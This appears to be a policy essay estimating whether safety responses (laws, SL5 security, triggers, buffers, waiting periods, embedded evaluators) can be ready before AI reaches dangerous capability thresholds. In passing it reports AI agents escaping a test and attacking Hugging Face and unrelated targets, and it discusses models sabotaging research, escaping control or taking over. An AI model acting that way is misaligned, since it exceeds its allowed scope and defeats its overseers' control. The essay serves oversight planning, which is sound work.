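| Median response time | Margin between the medians | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | +5.5 months | 89% |
| 6 months | +3.5 months | 74% |
| 12 months | −2.5 months | 37% |
| 18 months | −8.5 months | 18% |
| 24 months | −14.5 months | 9% |

A six-month response looks comfortably fast but is late about one time in four, and a 12-month response looks too slow but is in time more than one time in three. The table also shows that saving four months helps a 12-month response more than a 24-month one. Cutting a response from 12 months to eight raises its chance of being in time from 37 percent to 60 percent, while cutting one from 24 months to 20 raises it only from 9 percent to 15 percent.

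These chances depend on the assumed spreads. If the spread of the warning time were 1 instead of 0.5, responses taking 4, 12 and 24 months would have a 78, 42 and 20 percent chance of finishing in time. The wider spread lowers the chance for the 4-month response and raises it for the 24-month one.

The calculation also assumes that the two times are independent, which they may not be. If AI speeds up its own development, it may also speed up some safety research, so short warning times would tend to come with short response times. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the two times, the chances become 96, 32 and 3 percent. But a short warning could also overload the people who have to respond, making the response time longer.

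Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend, without the arithmetic, that planners use forecasts to build scenarios rather than to optimise around a single date. Defence planners prepare for contingencies such as a conflict over Taiwan even if they think the likelihood is low. By that standard, a 9 percent chance of being in time can justify starting a two-year project if the harm it might prevent is large enough compared with its cost.

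### The argument that warning now comes too late

Some people think doubling times are already so short that warning no longer helps. Their best argument concerns dangers inside AI companies, such as a model that sabotages its developer's research or escapes the developer's control. Filters and patches are quick, but they mostly protect against people who misuse AI or attack other people's computers. The measures that might contain such a model include SL5 isolation, a binding law, an international halt and better alignment methods. Each takes more than a year or an unknown amount of time. If the danger is less than a year away, a warning today comes too late for any of them.

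Several well-informed people, including Amodei, think it could be that close. In September, he warned that a swarm of agents could be able to take over the internet in six to 12 months, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's escaped agents did little economic harm, but he thinks a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could have been catastrophic. In early December, the period he gave, March to September 2027, was three to nine months away. With three months' warning, only a company's pause and a new set of filters would be ready in time.

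The second forecast is about full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without needing human researchers. After METR's report on Anthropic, Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation put this less than a year away, with no clear bottlenecks. He also quoted Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data. If that trend continued, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

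The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters on the team now think this will probably happen in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They used several methods:

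| Method | Predicted date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The project's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing benefit that software researchers get from each gain in AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
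| Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The dates are about 16 months apart, and the earliest one depends on a doubtful assumption. The model runs that match METR's finding usually assume that AI already had good research taste in September 2026, equal to a median human researcher's in the typical run. That assumption is hard to reconcile with METR's own tests, in which AI models designed no evaluations that METR's staff found useful.

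The group's record is another reason for caution. In mid-August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had become only slightly shorter and that the group felt somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50 percent chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, the group took METR's findings to mean that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of this at less than 4 percent.

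This surprise supports the argument in one way, because the acceleration came before even the boldest forecasters in the group had warned of it. But a model that has just failed badly is a weak basis for a precise new date. The evidence behind the change is also hard to check. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors.

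OpenAI's schedule is slower. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a fuller automated researcher, still working under human supervision, by March 2028. That date is a company target rather than a neutral forecast, but it would leave about 16 months from METR's November report instead of three to 13.

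The slower responses could arrive in time if the fast forecasts overstate the speed of progress by enough. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that each claim behind these forecasts combines a direction with a speed. Someone can agree that AI will automate AI research and still doubt that it will do so within a year. A 12-month law would be ready by the working-month threshold if the doubling time were 4.6 months instead of 3.6, a modest forecasting error. A 26-month international halt would need a doubling time of about ten months, and 46 months of work on SL5 would need 17.5. Anyone who expects the halt or SL5 to arrive in time therefore has to explain why progress will be much slower than any recent trend, or why the danger will come well after the threshold.

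### Whether slow adoption gives people more time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known explanation of the second kind in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a new species. Such technologies take far longer to put to use than to invent. Factories, for example, needed decades to gain much from electric power because their owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods. If AI spreads in the same way, its largest effects on society will come years after a laboratory crosses a threshold, and even slow legislation might be ready in time.

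Slow adoption is a good reply to warnings about mass unemployment or an overnight transformation of the economy, but a much weaker one to warnings about cyberattacks. A hospital has to train staff, protect patient data and satisfy regulators before it relies on a new model, while a criminal can start using one the same day. Slow adoption can also make the problem worse, because defenders have to adopt new tools and install patches too.

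Slow adoption gives no extra time to respond to dangers inside a laboratory. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, so nobody outside the company had to adopt them first. AI companies also adopt their own models faster than anyone else does.

Narayanan largely accepts this limit, saying in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the normal-technology view is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. The disagreement is therefore about whether such a discontinuity is close.

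In September, Anthropic published a chart showing the share of its research and development that AI had automated. Lifland and colleagues extended the trend to get their late-2027 date. In a separate argument about bottlenecks, Narayanan doubted that similar data supported such a forecast, because automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and neither guarantees faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need human engineers. They release software somewhat faster, though it is unclear whether users are better off.

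Narayanan expects AI research to go the same way, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the work between tasks that is hard to write down. Automating every task would therefore still leave a human bottleneck, which Narayanan considers essential for keeping control. Progress could even suffer if researchers who all use similar models start to have similar ideas.

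The published evidence from Anthropic counts against part of this argument. METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before while people were still doing the work between tasks. Progress can therefore speed up enough to halve the warning time even while a human bottleneck remains. Google's finding of no significant acceleration fits Narayanan's expectation better, but the warning time depends on the fastest company.

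Narayanan also agrees that human control could break down at full recursive self-improvement, when AI builds AI in a closed loop, and he calls this a more important and practical target for regulation than limits on computing power. His position is therefore less relaxed than the phrase "normal technology" suggests. A rule targeting full recursive self-improvement would have to be in force before it begins, and would take about as long to pass as any other rule.

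### Whether weak judgement gives people more time

Another reply is that current models are much better at tasks with quick, clear feedback than at work that calls for judgement. Training on automatically checked answers works for code but not for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

In METR's November tests, the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that this was no surprise.

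OpenAI's internal data show a similar gap in ordinary research. Its agents finish 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On METR's test tasks, the best public models succeed about half the time when the task would take a person 27 hours. If the equivalent length for real research is about three hours, it is a ninth of METR's figure. Closing that gap would take 3.2 doublings, which would add about 11 months to the warning at the current pace. We would then have 21 months of warning, rather than 9.5, before AI could do research tasks that take a person a working month. That is long enough for the US testing law but not for an international halt.

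Naam finds an even larger gap when models must succeed 80 percent of the time. Extending METR's trend to the best models of 1 September gives a task length of about 27 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real work, which would be about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that the real-work figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts.

Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible, which could explain a good part of the gap. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete eight out of every nine possible ones to reach 80 percent, so its measured time horizon would be much shorter than its real ability suggests. The 46 percent figure is less sensitive to this problem, so the 11-month correction seems safer than one based on 12 minutes.

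That correction applies only to dangers that require good research judgement. Full recursive self-improvement probably requires it, because the models would have to decide what to work on. Hacking mostly doesn't, because attackers get quick feedback. Amodei's swarm doesn't need to be wise either. OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. This was very poor judgement by human standards, and it made them more dangerous.

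People can also supply the judgement that models lack. OpenAI writes that its staff still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. If staff make those decisions while thousands of agents write code and run experiments, a company's progress could speed up a good deal before any model has good judgement. Models' judgement may also improve, as Kinniment and colleagues found that models were getting better at hard-to-score tasks too. It would be reasonable to add some months to forecasts of full self-improvement to account for weak judgement, but risky to do the same for forecasts of cyberattacks.

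### Whether a late or partial response still helps

The last reply is that even if the fast forecasts are right, a late response can still have value. The margin shows only whether a measure is ready when the threshold is crossed, and many dangers continue for years afterwards.

As an invented example, suppose that after the crossing there is a 2 percent chance of a serious attack each month, and that a protective measure reduces it to 0.5 percent. Over two years, the chance of at least one attack is 38 percent without the measure and 11 percent if it is ready at the start. If the measure arrives three months late, the chance is 15 percent, so it still provides about 85 percent of the benefit. Even if it arrives a year late, it reduces the chance to 26 percent.

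An incomplete response can still reduce risk. A company that can't reach SL5 in time can still limit how fast data leaves its systems, and it can run the riskiest experiments on a prototype isolated network while engineers finish the rest. Amodei similarly argues for an extra year or two of alignment work, which he expects to reduce the risk greatly, though he doesn't claim it would solve the problem.

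This seems to be the best of the three replies for cyberattacks and other misuse, because those dangers recur and people can recover from most incidents. It works less well for events that can happen only once. If thieves copy a model's weights in the first month, security added in the fourth month can't get them back. Lifland and colleagues warn that if a Superhuman AI Researcher comes soon, China will probably be able to steal the method for training it, and perhaps the weights too.

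They are even more worried about alignment. They believe companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position. In that case, most of the risk falls in a short period around the crossing. If a misaligned model gains lasting control in the first month or not at all, a safeguard that arrives three months late has no effect.

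Partial measures can still help with such dangers if they delay the crossing. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down much. A company can pause within about a month of the first signs of trouble. If a general slowdown delayed the working-month crossing by six months, the chance that a 12-month response would be in time would rise from 37 to 64 percent. But a company that pauses alone delays the crossing by no more than its lead over its closest rival, so most of the six months would have to come from several developers slowing down together.

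The chance of being ready in time also depends on the threshold. Under the same assumptions as before, a 46-month effort to reach SL5 has about a 1 percent chance of being ready when models reach the working month. For the working year, the chance is 15 percent. Since the task force started in March 2025, about 25 months of work remain, which raises the chance to 43 percent. If the task force had decided in 2025 that it was too late to start, the chance would now be much lower.

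Sarma and colleagues draw the same conclusion about forecasts that put human-level AI one to four years away. If those forecasts are right, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late, but they call this "an argument for urgency" rather than a reason not to prepare.

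## Ways to gain time

People can improve the margin by starting the response earlier, finishing it faster, or slowing AI progress so that models reach the threshold later. Sometimes a small gain is enough. At the present pace, a 12-month response would finish 2.5 months after models reach the working-month threshold, so gaining three months in any of these ways would let it finish in time.

### Pre-agreed triggers

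A pre-agreed trigger is an observable result that sets off a response chosen in advance, without a new decision. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, called such rules "if-then commitments" in a 2024 report. For example, if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, then its developer must hold the model back until strong filters are in place.

A trigger saves the time that people would spend deciding. In the network example, deciding took three of the twelve months. Without that step, the response takes nine months, and its chance of being ready before models reach the working month rises from 37 to 53 percent under the same assumptions. In August, OpenAI restricted its work on Astra within a day, partly because its rules already required it.

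A company can also drop its own triggers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a commitment to hold back dangerous models, which the company weakened nine months later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. One critic, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the change, recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always presented the policy as an explicit commitment. Anthropic's reasoning may be right, but it implies that voluntary triggers are least reliable in a close race, when they matter most.

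Anthropic's current policy still has thresholds. Anthropic counts the one for AI research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expects to build rather than those it has.

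The announcement commits Anthropic to pursue goals such as stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development, but it did not trigger a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that these goals are not hard commitments. Anthropic does promise to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. But it may never have that evidence, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

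Triggers can also go off late. METR noted that Anthropic's models may have crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July, almost four months before the announcement. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in the private version of its August report that the speedup had plausibly exceeded a factor of 2. Four months of uncertainty about whether a trigger has gone off would use up more time than skipping the decision saves.

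The people who design a trigger can choose whether to risk a late warning or a false alarm. A false alarm makes the company carry out the whole response for nothing. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval reaching up to 66 hours. A 24-hour trigger would have gone off then if it used the top of the interval, but perhaps not until November if it used the central estimate. Using the top makes sense for responses that are easy to undo, such as a two-week pause.

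### Safety buffers

A safety buffer is a deliberate gap between the level that triggers the response and the threshold. Companies can measure it in effective computing power, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same computing power counts for twice as much.

buffer time in months = 12 × log(size of buffer) ÷ log(growth per year)

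If a company acts when its models are a factor of four below the threshold, that buffer lasts about 7 months when effective computing power grows tenfold a year and about 5 months when it grows thirtyfold. Anthropic's policy gives ninefold yearly growth as an example of normal progress and 81-fold as double that speed. At 81-fold growth, the buffer lasts less than 4 months.

The time starts to run when a model enters the buffer, even if nobody notices. In the worst case, the model enters it the day after a test, and the company finds out only at the next test.

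| Growth per year | Fourfold buffer lasts | Time left if tests are 3 months apart | Time left if tests are 6 months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7.2 months | 4.2 months | 1.2 months |
| 30 times | 4.9 months | 1.9 months | −1.1 months |
| 81 times | 3.8 months | 0.8 months | −2.2 months |

Anthropic originally promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the policy's 2024 revision, reports that the company extended the three-month interval to six months because it had found that frequent tests left its teams too little time for thorough ones. Testing less often is reasonable when models are far from the threshold, but the table shows that it works badly when they are close and progress is fast.

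Anthropic's current policy requires a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The policy's main text sets no buffer measured in computing power, although it suggests that earlier thresholds with lighter measures may be sensible. Anthropic can declare its AI research threshold met on the basis of expected progress, so that threshold already partly serves as a buffer.

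Buffers also make up for weak tests. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee admitted that the company's tests had fallen well short of bringing out its models' full abilities. The employee thought the risk was still low because the models were so far from the thresholds, but that argument gets weaker as each doubling in capability brings models closer to them.

A slow response needs a buffer that starts very early. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 12-month response needs a buffer of 3.3 doublings, or a factor of ten. For the working-month threshold, the company would have to act when models reached a time horizon of 17 hours, which by METR's trend happened in early September. A 24-month response would have had to start at 1.6 hours, which models passed in 2025, when few people would have agreed to pay for it.

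Wide buffers cause many false alarms. Companies can limit the cost by taking cheap measures first, such as designing a secure network, and leaving expensive ones until models are closer to the threshold. But a buffer fails if capability jumps across it, as happened on the UK's hardest network test.

### Laws and powers prepared in advance

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI development before long, perhaps after more accidents. Leicht warns that if nobody has worked out the mechanisms and drafted a bill by then, policymakers will turn to a flawed version.

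Drafting standards before a law passes can save months. The estimate of 18 months for a US testing law includes six months for agencies to write standards. If experts wrote them while the bill was still waiting for a vote, the law could take effect after 12 months, and its chance of being in time for the working month would rise from 18 to 37 percent. If the alarm is false, the government has wasted some drafting time. The draft could also address the wrong danger, but drafting takes little enough work that officials could prepare several versions.

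A standing emergency power saves more time because officials don't have to wait for a vote. The United States has taken a small step in this direction. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes an executive order from June that told agencies to develop a classified testing process and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models could then give the government confidential access for a review. That may help officials notice a danger sooner, but it doesn't give them the power to stop a model.

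Amodei's November essay proposes that second power, which would let the government block a model's release, and also its training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports this, but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A mistaken order could cost a company months of revenue and deprive defenders of a useful tool. Officials could also use the power to punish a company they disliked, so any law creating it should provide for quick court review.

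### A warning system modelled on bank supervision

After the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors began to watch for risks building up across many banks at once, and to require larger reserves when lending grew too fast. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes a similar system for the models that AI companies use internally. It addresses the risk that people may discover a danger without anyone acting on it, and that reviews of single models can miss a problem emerging at several companies.

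The system has two layers. In the first, company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators send reports to a government coordinator, who sorts them by severity. The coordinator passes each report to a standing group for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Every group has a written plan for its first steps, such as cutting a model off from the network, so nobody has to work out during an emergency who is responsible.

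The second layer sets the safeguards for each model using three scores. One estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

compute at risk = effective computing power × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each rated from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. One score multiplies both ratings by the model's computing power, so a model with half the maximum autonomy and a fifth of the maximum reach scores a tenth of its computing power. Another score counts hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. A hundred hours by a fully independent tester with complete access count as 100, or as 20 if the tester can use only the public interface. The last score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack.

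A company with a risky or poorly tested model would need stronger isolation, more audits or slower deployment. Mehta calls these extra safeguards buffers, by analogy with bank reserves, though the term here doesn't mean a distance below a threshold. The requirements would tighten when capabilities surged across the industry and relax during a plateau. This suits the timing problem well because warning time shrinks during surges. A dangerous test result could tighten the controls at once, but only part of the system would work without a new decision. The coordinator would keep the final say and have to explain each decision publicly.

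Mehta also wants regular exercises. In one, an insider tries to smuggle out a model, and in another, several companies' capabilities jump at the same time. The organisers would record how quickly people sorted the reports, applied the countermeasures and found the insider. Those figures would be valuable because hardly anyone has timed a response to an AI danger more than once. Exercises take some staff time even if the danger never comes, and their main weakness is that the real emergency may look different.

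Mehta lists seven ways the whole system could fail. Industry could capture the coordinator, or the government could use the reports for surveillance or retaliation. Compliance costs could entrench the largest companies, other countries might not take part, and strict rules could drive research underground. Companies might race past a milestone before tougher requirements applied, or hide their progress. They could also game the scores, as banks have done by choosing favourable assumptions about their own risks. One remedy Mehta suggests for government abuse is an expiry date, so that the system lapses unless legislators renew it. But the Patriot Act shows that they may keep renewing it.

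Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks has limits. Auditors can check a bank's accounts, but nobody keeps accounts of AI capability. Markets reprice a bank's risk every day, and central banks can rescue the system if the reserves run out. AI has no equivalent of either, and its capabilities can change within weeks. The American agencies that Mehta suggests as coordinators also have no authority to demand reports.

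The first layer looks more useful for now, because agencies and companies could agree on plans and rehearse them voluntarily. The scores need much more work. Even the weights for testers' access are placeholders, and precise-looking numbers could reassure people who ought to be worried.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who already work inside a company can shorten the detection lag. In September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give a team of them ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic has since started working with such evaluators, and Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to do the same.

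Outsiders who rely on Anthropic's risk reports may wait three to six months for the next one, and its information can be 30 days old when it comes out. Anthropic then asks its external reviewers to comment within 30 days. An evaluator embedded in the company could hear about a new model on the day staff start using it. If the evaluator raises a false alarm, the company loses little beyond the staff time spent answering questions, though the arrangement also carries some risk of leaks.

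But evaluators only find problems, and somebody else has to act on them. Evaluators also may not be able to show the public what they found. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk at Anthropic, but the company's redactions make it easier for officials to dismiss such a warning.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic also advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply for one. Karpf expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the company collapsed.

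The record so far is better than that comparison suggests. METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold, at a time when the company was preparing to sell shares and would not have wanted the question raised. Karpf's argument is stronger on enforcement, since a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also end their access.

### Waiting periods

During a waiting period, a company cannot use a new model to make future models more capable. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would observe a 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier. According to Parekh, staff can still use the model for safety and security work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the period may grow longer. He also proposes that the law require a waiting period for the whole industry, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency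 could extend.

The table shows the most time these periods could gain, assuming that companies train one new frontier model per doubling and that all progress stops during each wait.

| Waiting period | Share of a 3.6-month doubling | Warning time, one working month |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 9.5 months |
| 14 days | about an eighth | 10.7 months |
| 60 days | just over half | 14.6 months |
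| 90 days | about four-fifths | 17.2 months |

The real gain is smaller because most work continues. Researchers still have their own ideas, their computers and the previous model. If the rule covers every small improvement, they always work with AI that is slightly out of date. At the present pace, a model 14 days old has a time horizon 8 or 9 percent shorter than the newest one. For a model 60 to 90 days old, the difference is 32 to 43 percent.

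Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that the waits apply to every incremental improvement. If the working-month threshold were also delayed by two months, a response that takes 12 months would have a 48 percent chance of being in time, up from 37 percent. A two-week delay would raise the chance only to 40 percent.

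The length of the wait also determines which tests can be finished during it. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest network in four days, but METR's examination of Anthropic took eleven weeks. A 14-day wait is long enough for a test like AISI's but not for one like METR's, which would take up most of a 90-day wait.

An earlier proposal, from mid-November, would make the rule easier to check. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggested that developers send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each new version of a model. The developer could then use that version only for safety tests for a fixed number of days, starting at ten and possibly rising to 90. Training could continue during that time, because pausing it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named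 version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing harm.

Anthropic announced no comparable role for an auditor, so the company presumably decides which models advance the frontier and what counts as safety work. Safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work, since research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too. Researchers can also prepare experiments during the wait and run them all on day 15. As worded, the rule restricts only Anthropic's own use, so if the company released a model during the wait, a customer could use it for AI research. That gap matters less for now because, as Constantin reports, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

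If the danger turns out not to be real, a waiting period harms the company less than a full pause, because it keeps training and can still sell its existing models. A longer wait does more harm, and a company that waits alone may lose ground to its rivals. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of that competition and of pressure from investors.

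### Objections to the 14-day rule

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. If six more generations of Claude lie between the start of full self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, a 14-day wait for each would gain 84 days in total. Häggström considers even this estimate generous, because it assumes that nothing progresses during the waits and that there will be as many as six generations.

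Lifland's estimates of two to four weeks suggest that Häggström is right that the calculation is generous. The same calculation would give a gain of 12 to 18 months for six waits of 60 to 90 days, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to spend on alignment. In Lifland's model, those longer waits would gain no more than about five months. Even the legal version of the proposal would therefore probably provide much less time than Amodei wants.

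Häggström's deeper objection is that Amodei compares the rule with having no rule, when Anthropic could also stop building such models. Häggström argues that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whether or not its competitors follow. Amodei rejects stopping for the same reasons he rejects any other pause, chiefly that authoritarian states might build them first. He also argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

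Amodei also believes that good practices spread. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. Lifland, too, sees some value in practising a short wait before a longer one becomes necessary. If other companies adopt the rule and lengthen it, 14 days could be a useful start, but it is too soon after the announcement to know whether they will.

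Karpf, writing in September before Anthropic announced the rule, objects to letting AI companies set the pace at all. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to commercial ambition, and notes that it did not stop Anthropic from preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also argues that the proposals tend to favour Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way.

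Anthropic's retreat from its earlier commitment to hold back dangerous models supports that last point. However, Amodei's November proposals partly answer the objection, because a government agency would control the longer waiting period and could block dangerous models. Karpf's argument then supports making the wait compulsory rather than rejecting it. But a compulsory wait needs a law, and if that law takes as long as the US testing law, companies' voluntary rules will have to cover the first year or more.
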